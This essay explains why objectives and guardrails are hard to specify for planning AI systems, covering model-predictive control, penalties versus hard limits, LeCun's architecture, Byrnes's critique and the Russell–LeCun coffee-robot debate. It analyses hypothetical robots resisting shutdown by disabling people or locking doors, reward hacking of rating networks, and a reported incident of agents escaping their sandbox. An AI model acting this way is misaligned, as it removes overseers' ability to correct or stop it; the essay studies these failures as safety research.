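# Why objectives and guardrails are hard to specify for AI systems that plan and act in the world

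## How a planning system uses objectives and guardrails

A planning system predicts the results of various courses of action, then takes the one whose predicted result scores best. Many driverless cars work this way, and so do the controllers of chemical plants and some robot arms. People decide what the score rewards and what it forbids, and the system's safety depends on those decisions and on whether its predictions are accurate. Specifying all this in a form that a computer can use has proved difficult. Isaac Asimov wrote short stories about the difficulty in the 1940s, and AI researchers have been proposing remedies since at least the 1990s.

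The *planner* searches over possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. The *world model* makes these predictions by taking the current state and an action and outputting the next state. The *objective* is what the designers want the planner to achieve, expressed as a number. If smaller is better, the number comes from a *cost function*; a *reward function* is the same thing with the sign reversed. A *guardrail* is anything meant to exclude harmful plans. The *specification* is the objective and guardrails in the form the machine uses. "Drive safely" becomes a specification only once someone has said how to calculate it.

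### The planning loop

The standard version of the loop is model-predictive control, or MPC. For a car it goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate the current state from the sensors: position, speed, what is nearby.
2. Propose many sequences of steering and braking for the next few seconds.
3. Run each sequence through the world model to predict where it leads.
4. Score each predicted future with the cost function, and reject any that breaks a hard rule.
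5. Execute the first action of the best sequence.
6. Throw the rest of the sequence away, look again, and start over.

If x is the state and u is the action, the planner searches for the actions that minimise g(x₀, u₀) + g(x₁, u₁) + … + h(xₙ). Here g is the cost of each step, h is the cost of the final state, and n is the *horizon*, the number of steps in the plan. Every x and u must also stay within a permitted set.

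The system discards most of each plan it computes so that it can correct itself when events differ from its prediction. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to chemical engineering in the 1970s. Chemical processes changed slowly enough for the computers of that time to finish the calculation, and engineers could write safety requirements such as temperature limits directly into the problem. Robots now run the same loop tens or hundreds of times a second.

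How far ahead a planner looks affects safety. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes too late because its controller doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres a second every second. It needs 75 metres to stop, but if its planner looks only two seconds ahead, it considers only the next 60 metres. By the time an obstacle appears in any predicted path, every available plan ends in a collision. The planner follows its rule against collisions until no available plan can satisfy it. The usual remedy is to require each plan to end in a state known to be manageable, such as a speed from which the car can still stop.

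The world model in this loop can be learned from data instead of written as equations by an engineer. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used a world model trained on video to control a robot arm. The planner was given a picture of the desired end state and searched for actions whose predicted outcome was closest to that picture, as measured in the model's internal representation. The arm carried out one action, and then the planner searched again. The cost function measures only the distance to the goal image, so knocking over a cup along the way matters only to the extent that it changes the final picture.

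A score of this kind can mislead the planner even when the predictions are perfect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. They had the planner look five steps ahead on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% of the time when the target was twenty steps away. This is partly because closeness to the target is a poor measure of progress. A gripper may have to move away from its final position to grasp an object first.

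Many robots don't plan in this sense. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands directly, using a mapping learned from examples. *DexWorldModel* (2026) calls such models "fundamentally reactive" because they don't explicitly predict consequences. A purely reactive system has nowhere for an engineer to add a rule such as "reject any plan with more than a 1% chance of collision", so changing its behaviour mostly means changing its training. A planner does have a place for such rules, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposed "cost module" is meant to take advantage of this. But a planner's search can also find actions that no human demonstrated and no designer thought to forbid. Alrasheed and colleagues combined the two designs by letting a world model choose among eight actions proposed by a vision-language-action model, which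 raised success from 65% to 77%.

### What "guardrail" covers

Engineers use the word "guardrail" for several different devices. A *penalty term* lowers a plan's score for an unwanted outcome, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every accepted plan must meet, whatever else the plan would gain. A separate check outside the planner can reject a plan after the planner has chosen it.

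The word "guardrail" is used even more loosely for chatbots. *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026), by the digital agency dxw, points out that a guardrail may be only a polite instruction in a prompt, or a second AI checking the first. Neither enforces a hard stop, and the word can lead users to believe that the bad outcome cannot happen. dxw also gives the case for keeping the metaphor, which is that real guardrails are imperfect too. People climb over balcony railings, and motorway barriers sometimes fail.

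The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions more broadly whether talk of guardrails oversimplifies risk control, and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed strategies, especially for general-purpose AI. The objection has some merit. A steel barrier stops a car even if nobody foresaw the crash, and however much of a hurry the driver is in. A planning system with a penalty term can still choose a harmful action if the action gains enough on the rest of its objective to outweigh the penalty. A hard constraint rules out such an action regardless of the gain, but only if the system's world model predicts the harm.

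### Two routes

The choice between an objective and a guardrail can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. A car can follow route A, which takes 10 seconds and has a 2% risk of collision, or route B, which takes 14 seconds and has a 0.1% risk.

If the designers use a penalty, they pick a weight w, the number of seconds of delay they consider as bad as one collision, and the planner minimises time plus w times the risk. Route A scores 10 + 0.02w and route B scores 14 + 0.001w. The planner chooses B only if 0.019w is more than 4, so w must exceed about 211. Designers who rate a collision as bad as three minutes' delay (w = 180) get a car that takes the dangerous route, which they could not have predicted from the weight alone. If they rate it as bad as five minutes' delay (w = 300), the car takes the safe route.

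Suppose they instead set a hard limit that no plan may carry more than a 1% risk of collision. The planner then rejects A before comparing times, and chooses B whatever the value of w.

The limit also keeps the car on B when conditions change in ways that make the penalty too weak to do so. If roadworks lengthen B to 20 seconds, the weight needed to choose it rises to about 526, so the car with w = 300 returns to A while the car with the limit stays on B. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that when designers face the same choice in training neural networks, a weight sets the rate at which safety is traded against other goals and determines the resulting level of safety only indirectly. They add that this makes it hard to notice when safety standards slip. Raising a limit from 1% to 2% is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight looks like routine tuning.

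Their other argument is that a limit can produce a choice that no weight can. Suppose a third route, C, takes 13 seconds with a 0.9% risk. Under the 1% limit, the planner picks C because it is the fastest route allowed. No value of w leads to that choice, because C beats A only if w is above about 273 and beats B only if w is below 125. As w rises, the planner switches directly from A to B.

C may not be the better choice, since it saves only one second over B at nine times the risk. A limit treats all risks below it as equally acceptable. It would also make the car take an hour's detour to reduce the risk from 1.01% to 0.99%. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences, and confine their argument to requirements that are not negotiable.

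Real planners behave much like the one in the toy example. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a simulated vehicle crossing a square with a randomly placed obstacle, a hundred times for each of three collision penalties. With a penalty of 1, the planner drove through the obstacle every time, because a crash was penalized less than going round. The average failure rate fell to 37.5% with a penalty of 10 and to 3.1% with a penalty of 100. At a penalty of 10, the failure rate ranged from under 10% to 100%, depending only on where the obstacle was. In a near-identical test, a planner with an explicit 1% risk limit had an average failure rate of just under 1%.

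Another experiment resembled the two-route choice, with a narrow passage leading straight to the goal and a longer way round. The planner took the passage when the risk limit was 10%, but at 1% it took the longer route, which about tripled the quantity it was minimizing.

A limit on risk makes a planner leave a margin for error, which a plain rule such as "stay out of the obstacle" does not. The best plan under a plain rule tends to run right along the edge of what the rule allows, since going wider takes longer. When Ono and colleagues tested a planner that ignored uncertainty, its path left no margin and had a 94.1% chance of hitting something once they added random disturbances. Their own planner, which was limited to a 0.1% chance of collision, stayed farther from obstacles and had a 0.0964% chance. That guarantee depends on how accurately the planner describes the disturbances, and in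 these simulations the description was correct.

People responsible for expensive machines often already think in terms of risk limits. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that before two Mars rovers landed, ground operators checked the probability of a safe landing against a fixed threshold when deciding whether to correct the course, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. By contrast, the paper calls penalties on failure "arbitrary". Its algorithm still uses a penalty internally, but it adjusts the penalty's weight until the planned risk is under the limit, so nobody has to guess the weight.

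Hard limits can also fail by ruling out every plan. If fog adds two percentage points to the risk of every route, then A, B and C all break the 1% limit and the planner has nothing to return. Stopping is another plan that someone has to provide, and it may not be safe. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) softens the constraints, so that breaking one adds a penalty to the objective and the controller can always return a solution.

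Unlike the earlier penalty, the softened limit penalizes only the excess over the limit. On a clear day, B and C incur no penalty, and A is penalized for being one percentage point over. Any penalty above 3 seconds for that point makes the planner choose C, as the hard limit would. More generally, a large enough penalty gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever some plan satisfies the constraint, a result that *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) relies on. In the fog, a penalty of 10 seconds per point makes the planner choose B, the route least over the limit. The drawback is that the planner will now accept a plan that it calculates is over the limit, and someone has to decide whether that is better than having no plan.

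### Three places to go wrong

All of this assumes that collisions are the right thing to count. The specification in the example includes only seconds and collisions, so it gives a scraped kerb the same weight as an injured pedestrian, and gives no weight to soaking people in a bus queue by driving through a puddle. The soaking is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the objective neither requires nor forbids. Tuning w or tightening the limit does not help, because both act only on collisions, and the soaking is not a collision. One question about any planner is therefore whether its designers specified the right thing.

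Defining what to avoid, such as a collision, is separate from deciding how the specification weighs it against the task. Two teams can agree on what a collision is and still build cars that choose differently, one taking A and the other B.

The system must also be able to predict whether a plan will violate the specification. Suppose the world model puts the risk of route A at 0.8% when the true figure is still 2%. Route A now satisfies the hard limit, and the planner takes it because it is faster. The specification is what the designers intended, but the car runs twice the risk they meant to allow. The same error affects the penalty version less abruptly. It raises the weight needed to choose B from 211 to about 571, so a car with w = 300 switches to A, but one with w = 1,000 still chooses B.

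In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish a wrong prediction from an unsafe choice among predictions. Their example is a robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind something else. The robot loses track of the obstacle in its internal state, so the world model predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. By the time the error is discovered, the robot may have no room to stop. A planner that compares thousands of candidate plans also tends to favour those whose results the model wrongly rates as good, which is known as model exploitation.

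## LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Yann LeCun proposes to make planners safe by building guardrails into the cost function and never letting the system change them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a complete agent along these lines. LeCun calls the document a position paper and credits almost all of its ideas to earlier researchers. His own contribution is mainly in combining them.

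### The modules

LeCun divides the agent into six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model predicts the results of the agent's actions.
- The cost module reduces any state, current or predicted, to a single number, which LeCun calls "energy" and compares to discomfort.
- The actor proposes series of actions and searches for one with a low total cost.
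- Short-term memory stores states together with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

LeCun points out that the modules together run the same loop as model-predictive control, except that the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function from experience. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the cost and improve a plan gradually rather than by trial and error.

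For a state s, the cost module computes

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

and the cost of a plan is the sum of C(s) over all the states it passes through.

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, a weighted sum of hard-wired terms that the agent can't alter by learning. LeCun suggests terms that penalize excessive force on the robot's body, dangerous heat and a low battery. Other terms would reward standing up, meeting new situations or being in human company, and would penalize human pain. He expects these terms to determine the agent's basic character.

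TC is the *critic*, which predicts the intrinsic cost that a state will lead to later. It learns from the agent's memory by taking a stored state, estimating the intrinsic cost some time afterwards, and adjusting itself to reduce the squared difference between that estimate and the recorded cost. A robot that is far from its charger with a quarter of its battery left incurs no intrinsic cost yet, but if such states have usually led to a flat battery, the critic gives them a high cost. The actor can then account for consequences beyond the end of its plan. A car that plans only two seconds ahead could learn in this way to avoid high speeds in poor visibility, though its memory would first have to contain some collisions, either real or simulated by the world model.

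The configurator sets the weights u and v so that the agent pursues different subgoals at different times. For a robot assembling parts, it might increase the weight on a critic term that measures how far the nut is from being on the screw.

LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour. Engineers can program it directly, write an objective, train the agent to copy an expert's actions, or have it infer an objective from what the expert does. He thinks writing an objective is much easier than programming the behaviour. He also thinks it is more robust, because a programmed behaviour may stop working when conditions change, while a planner can look for another way to reach the same goal. This is a good argument for planners, but it also explains why they need guardrails, since a planner looking for a way round an obstacle can find one that nobody would have approved.

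Because the future is uncertain, LeCun has the world model produce several predictions for each plan. If each step can turn out in three ways, a ten-step plan has 59,049 possible futures, so the actor can examine only a selection. The actor then minimises the average cost, or a combination of the average and the variance, to reduce risk. Neither is a substitute for the explicit risk limits that Ono and colleagues tested, because a plan with a low average cost can still carry a small chance of collision, and variance penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones.

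### Guardrails as instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, called for AI systems with something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, LeCun wanted to hardwire AI systems so that "the only actions they can take" are ones that serve the goals people set and respect the guardrails, a design he calls "objective-driven AI". He considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and wanted many simpler ones as well. His examples of the simpler ones, in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, were "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.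 LeCun compared these guardrails to instincts that evolution hardwired into animals.

The simple rules are much closer to something an engineer could write. A system that detects people and predicts its own path can estimate the risk of running someone over. Submission is harder to measure. It also seems to be a late addition, since the social drives in the 2022 paper include empathy, a liking for human company and a liking for praise, but not obedience.

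"The only actions they can take" means that the design itself prevents the agent from breaking its guardrails, not just that the agent will usually behave well. LeCun may have had a stricter design in mind by 2025, but the one he set out in 2022 does not rule out violations.

### Whether the guardrails would hold

The 2022 design adds guardrail costs to the other costs, so guardrails are penalties rather than hard constraints. A kitchen robot, for example, might have a cost of 1 for every second until it delivers some plates, and a guardrail cost of 5 for every second its arm moves within reach of a person. Going straight past someone takes 4 seconds, one of them within reach, for a total of 9. Waiting 10 seconds for the person to leave and then taking the same route gives a total of 14. The actor therefore chooses the plan that violates the guardrail. LeCun doesn't give this example, but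 the result follows from his formula.

Meta AI's summary of the proposal, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, supports this reading by listing "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as a form of discomfort, alongside damage to the agent. Even what Meta calls a constraint is therefore a cost that the planner can trade against other costs.

LeCun could answer that a large enough penalty gives the same result as a hard constraint whenever some plan satisfies the constraint. But to choose that penalty, engineers must know the most that a plan could gain by breaking the rule. Part of that gain comes from the estimates of the critic, a learned component that may be wildly wrong about an unfamiliar state. If the critic greatly overrates a state, the error can outweigh a penalty that was large enough for every realistic case. A simple fix would be for the actor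 to discard any plan that breaks a guardrail before it compares costs. LeCun's architecture permits this, since it allows search methods that don't need smooth costs, but he doesn't propose it. The fix would also bring back the problem of what to do when every plan breaks the rule.

The weights are another weak point. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed to both learning and outside modification, so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. But he fixes only the terms and lets the configurator change their weights. He warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives "difficult to control", including "cost terms that implement safety guardrails", and suggests that simple reweighting may be more appropriate there. However, simple reweighting can still switch a guardrail off, without changing its code, by setting its weight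 to zero.

LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. If it learned only from whether the agent finished its tasks, training would tend to make it give guardrails low weights wherever they slowed the work down. Engineers could prevent this by holding the guardrail weights constant or setting a minimum for each, but LeCun does not specify either.

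Some of the agent's actions would bypass the cost module. LeCun gives the agent two ways of acting, which he compares to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The slow one, "Mode-2", is planning. In the fast one, "Mode-1", a policy module goes directly from the perceived state to an action, without using the world model or the cost. The agent still records how bad its current state is, but this doesn't affect the action. Guardrails influence Mode-1 only through training, in which the policy learns to reproduce the actions that planning would have chosen. The policy will probably stay within the guardrails in familiar situations, because the plans it copied did, but nothing checks its actions in unfamiliar ones.

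The agent couldn't simply avoid Mode-1, because LeCun gives it a single world model that can serve only one task at a time, while several policies can run at once. A robot that was planning its side of a conversation while carrying a knife across the kitchen would presumably be carrying the knife in Mode-1. LeCun already lets the agent predict the next state during Mode-1, so that it can improve its world model when the prediction is wrong. A fairly simple remedy may be to have the cost module evaluate that prediction before the agent acts, although this would slow the reaction and occupy the world model.

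Finally, the intrinsic cost is fixed, but its input comes from the perception module or the world model, which the agent keeps training. The numbers that represent "a person is close to the knife" may therefore change, and the cost term would not change with them. A fire alarm set to go off at 100 degrees Fahrenheit would have a similar problem if someone replaced its thermometer with a Celsius one. A robot could take some readings, such as the force on a joint, directly from a sensor, but planning depends on future readings, which only the world model can predict.

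For longer tasks, LeCun wants the agent to plan at several levels, with each step of an abstract plan becoming a target for the level below. This makes guardrails harder to specify. A rule about arm movements can't apply at a level that doesn't represent arms, so engineers would need to place each guardrail at every level where a violation could show up. Hierarchical planning is difficult even without guardrails, and LeCun calls it "a largely unsolved problem."

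Most of these gaps could plausibly be fixed. A revised design could have guardrails that the planner can't trade away, but someone would still have to write them.

### Byrnes's critique

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes focuses on what the guardrail terms would contain. He accepts that an agent of this kind might be both capable and kind, but argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost to make it so, and that LeCun's suggestions would probably produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

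Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun suggests as intrinsic costs. Suppose a robot has a cost for a low battery, and its world model predicts a 5% chance that people will fail to recharge it, at a cost of 200. Relying on people therefore has an expected cost of 10. A plan to secure its own access to a charger at a cost of 2 scores better. Controlling its power supply has become an instrumental subgoal, even though no one gave the robot a desire for independence. People might also cause the robot pain or fail to give it anything new to explore, so plans that reduce its dependence on them will score better.

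Byrnes thinks removing these three drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell lead to the same subgoals. He also considers the suggestion that people treat their AI systems well, as good employers treat their staff. He replies that this works with most humans because they have separate motives for kindness and fairness. Sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, but don't reliably return kindness.

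None of this applies to a robot arm that plans a few seconds ahead and has no representation of what people might decide. But LeCun wants to build agents that can plan over long periods and in abstract terms. The critic would let them look even further ahead, because it is meant to predict costs beyond the end of the plan.

Everything therefore depends on the terms that are supposed to make the agent care about people. LeCun describes these in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether those nearby are experiencing joy, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted total of these ratings, with a negative weight on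 pain. Engineers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

In Byrnes's example, a robot could get near-perfect ratings under this system by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin drips. In their delirium, they might thank it continually. Company, joy and praise would be at the maximum, and there would be no pain. Byrnes doesn't say that the agent would necessarily do this, but he thinks something similar is likely.

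The rating network would also have to rate situations unlike any in its training videos, and the critic would have to rate plans unlike anything the agent had experienced. Neural networks are unreliable on such inputs, and the planner would in effect be searching for the ones on which they fail. If the critic badly overrates one plan in 10,000, a planner that compares 100,000 plans will find about ten of these and rank them at the top.

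Byrnes gives an example in which videos of happy people trigger the rating network, so the agent starts making its own videos. While adjusting the video settings, it discovers that certain textures produce abnormally high ratings, and it plays a video with those textures on a loop. This may become a problem when people want to turn the video off.

Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing anything too different from the training data, but he thinks the obvious versions of this penalty would prevent the agent from learning new things or doing research. He is more positive about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. If researchers could see directly what the critic rates as good, they could correct it without needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

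### Replies to Byrnes

LeCun's proposal is a position paper, sketchy throughout and published partly to get comments, so it may seem unfair to demand working code from it. Byrnes expected this objection and answered it with an analogy. If someone proposed to bioengineer a new intelligent species and devoted a few sentences to making it care about people, he would want all other work on the project to stop until someone had solved that part. Otherwise researchers might learn to build capable agents long before they learned to build kind ones. He agrees that the existence of kind humans is some evidence that the problem can be solved, but it isn't conclusive, since human kindness may depend on growing up with a human body in a human community.

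LeCun ends his paper with a list of what is missing, including how to train the world model from video, how the actor should search, how the memory should work and how the configurator should choose subgoals. The list doesn't include how to write the intrinsic cost. This omission strengthens Byrnes's case, although he doesn't mention it.

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the intrinsic cost would read the agent's internal representation rather than raw video, which might help it handle unfamiliar scenes. Byrnes agreed that it might, but thought it would make the rating harder. Someone can be physically comfortable and psychologically distressed. The human raters couldn't see which of these the agent was representing at a given moment, and the right rating might depend on it. Byrnes also asked how an immutable module could read a representation that was still changing.

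Peter McCluskey suggested training a network mainly on unlabelled text and video, so that it could predict how a typical person would feel. Byrnes replied that a network trained to predict the next frame of a video can't answer questions about feelings until someone adds labelled examples. With those examples, it is much the same as the rating network he had already described.

To address the changing representation, Roman Leventov proposed additional networks that would translate the agent's internal states into readable text. He also thought LeCun's distinction between fixed and trainable modules mattered less than it appeared, because a "fixed" module is one that engineers update only between versions. The world model could likewise learn slowly enough for everything that depends on it to keep up, including the critic, the translating networks, an "altruism controller" of his own design,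 and the public's understanding of the system. He suggested that its higher levels should change little over any five-year period. Leventov developed his ideas in further posts in May 2023, including one on training the agent to follow an "exemplary actor" based on a language model.

Leventov's proposal would help with the shifting representation, but the agent could hardly revise its most general concepts for years. That is a serious drawback for LeCun, who wants an agent that learns from experience. The exemplary actor would supply examples of good behaviour, but only if the language model's behaviour was good enough to copy. Leventov acknowledged that he didn't know how to train the translating networks alongside the critic, though he thought engineers could solve this.

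In interviews, LeCun has answered safety concerns of this kind by comparing AI to turbojets. He argues that engineers made jet engines safe by refining them over decades, until an airliner could reliably cross an ocean on two of them, and not by discovering a general principle. The comparison works fairly well for the simpler guardrails, since engineers can test a rule about swinging arms on a slow robot surrounded by dummies and correct its failures. It works less well for the problem that Byrnes describes. A more powerful planner is better at finding plans that its cost function scores wrongly, whereas extra power doesn't make an engine better at finding conditions in which its gauges give false readings. A guardrail that passed every test with a weak planner might therefore fail with a stronger one.

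Byrnes does think this kind of architecture has one advantage over a language model. Its parts are labeled, so researchers would know which was the world model and which was the critic, and could work on each separately. Another commenter doubted that the labels would mean much, because the actor and critic might each develop a partial world model. Byrnes has kept working on the problem, and in December 2025 he published a post titled "We need a field of Reward Function Design".

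### What LeCun's groups have built

Meta's V-JEPA 2, the robot-arm planner whose only cost is the distance to a goal image, partially implements the design. It has no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator, so it can't show whether LeCun's guardrails would work. One way to deal with the changing representation may be to freeze the perception network, as V-JEPA 2's developers did before training the part that predicts the results of the robot's actions. A guardrail term computed from the frozen network's output would have a stable input, but the robot's perception could no longer improve with experience.

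Adding even a simple guardrail to such a system would take some work. To keep the arm away from people, engineers would need a second term that measured how close the arm would come to anyone in each predicted state. They would have to train this term on the system's internal representation, check that it worked on predicted as well as observed states, and decide how heavily to weigh it against reaching the goal.

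After leaving Meta, LeCun founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that is building world models for industry, according to Constantin's *'I think he's completely deluded'* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion and reports that papers released by LeCun's circle in late May 2026 showed that current world models are brittle. If so, guardrails that rely on the models' predictions would be brittle too. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, the company's vice-president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" but would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). With partners, the company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. It is not publicly known whether its planners will have guardrail terms.

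LeCun has also commented on the failures of agents built on other principles. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun said that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. He called such incidents "totally preventable". Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) supports this, reporting that OpenAI had missed signs weeks earlier that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. But OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly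 as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can do exactly what its developers asked by means they would never have approved, if their instructions don't exclude those means. LeCun's own agents could fail in the same way if their designers left a necessary constraint out of the intrinsic cost.

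## The coffee-fetching robot and the argument over safeguard terms

LeCun was defending guardrail terms by 2019, three years before he published his architecture. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people expect an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They gave the example of orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females do not seek dominance. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

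LeCun shared the article on Facebook that September, and several well-known AI researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, objected that a machine can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, because it only needs a goal that it can't achieve once it is off.

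### Russell's example

Russell described a small Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual mathematical model of a planning problem. An MDP lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. In Russell's MDP, the only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Russell said that the best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would switch the robot off.

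Suppose delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1, and there is a 5% chance that the person will switch the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button that disables the person. Disabling the person is therefore an instrumental subgoal, like securing a charger in Byrnes's example. If the chance of a shutdown were one in a million, pressing the button would raise the expected reward by only a millionth, but the robot would still press it.

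This arithmetic is correct, and nobody in the thread found a mistake in it. But the result depends on Russell's assumptions that the robot has a way to disable the person, that using it carries no penalty and always works, and that the objective gives the person no weight. The other researchers mostly argued that real robots would differ in at least one of these respects.

Zador disputed the assumption that a robot could disable people without risk to itself. He argued that a robot that attacked someone would risk retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" built only to stop other robots from killing people. If pressing the button gives somebody a 10% chance of stopping the robot, the plan scores 0.90 and the robot leaves the person alone. Zador also compared the killer coffee robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a valid answer but not a natural or likely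 one.

The point about retaliation is good, but the threat of it protects people only while the robot is weak. A more capable robot might reduce the risk of retaliation to 3%, and then disabling the person scores 0.97 and is again the best option. The analogy with X and Y is less convincing, because a planner has no preference for natural solutions. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

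### The safeguard term

LeCun's main answer was that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but is also why manufacturers fit brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, similarly argued that anyone who built a coffee robot capable of killing would also give it priorities that put a human life above coffee. She added that getting such values into machines was still a research challenge.

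In Russell's example, a safeguard term works. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot presses the button that disables the person. Leaving the person alone scores 0.95. With a penalty of 0.04, pressing scores 0.96, so the robot still does it. With a penalty of 0.06, pressing scores 0.94, so the robot leaves the person alone. The penalty must exceed 0.05, the robot's gain from pressing when there is no penalty. More generally, if the coffee is worth V and the chance of a shutdown is p, the penalty must exceed pV. A penalty larger than V is therefore enough for any p.

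LeCun also noted that the robot loses its reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true for a single cup, but not if the robot has more cups to deliver. Suppose it makes one cup a day for 1,000 days, and each day there is a 5% chance that the person switches it off for good before the coffee arrives. The robot will deliver about 19 cups on average if it leaves the person alone, and 1,000 if it disables the person on the first day. The penalty now has to exceed 981, nearly 20,000 times the figure for one cup.

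The same calculation is relevant to LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. He may be right about animals, but in a planner a subgoal matters exactly as much as the reward that depends on it, which can be 0.05 or 981. With a hard constraint against disabling people, the penalty would not have to be recalculated for each task.

### The locked kitchen door

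Neither a penalty nor a hard constraint helps with an action it doesn't cover. Suppose the penalty for disabling the person is 0.1, twice what the single cup requires, and the kitchen door has a lock. If the robot locks the door, the person can't reach the off switch, and the penalty doesn't apply.

| Plan | Chance of delivering coffee | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
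| Disable the person | 100% | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Lock the kitchen door | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The planner locks the door. The safeguard works as written, but the person still can't switch the robot off. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but the robot might then block the doorway with a chair, or wait until the person is in the shower. Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, objected to LeCun's approach on these grounds. He thought there were too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies would have strong reasons to sell their systems before they had finished trying.

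A broader constraint would cover the effect instead of the method, for example "do nothing that makes it harder for people to switch you off". This rules out the button, the lock and the chair together. To turn it into something a planner can calculate, the designers would have to settle several questions:

- What does "harder" mean? If it means a lower probability that someone switches the robot off, then making good coffee breaks the rule, because satisfied people have less reason to reach for the switch. The designers could measure access instead, such as whether a person could get to the switch within five seconds.
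- Harder than when? The person may go out for the afternoon. A rule that someone must always be within five seconds of the switch would then forbid every plan. A rule that compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing needs a prediction of that as well.
- Which people count? The robot probably should close the door if a toddler is heading for a boiling kettle.
- What must the person know? If the robot hides a leak under a towel, the switch is still within reach, but the person no longer knows there is a reason to press it.

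For one robot in one kitchen, these questions probably have workable answers. Engineers could put the switch on a remote control, require the robot to stay within its range, and stop the robot whenever the signal drops. The difficulty grows with the number of things the robot can do and ways it can influence people. LeCun's "simple terms in the objective" describe fairly well what a simple robot needs, but he was offering them as protection against super-intelligent machines. Russell prefers a machine that is uncertain about its objective, as a way to avoid writing the full list of safeguard terms.

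### What happens to the things left out

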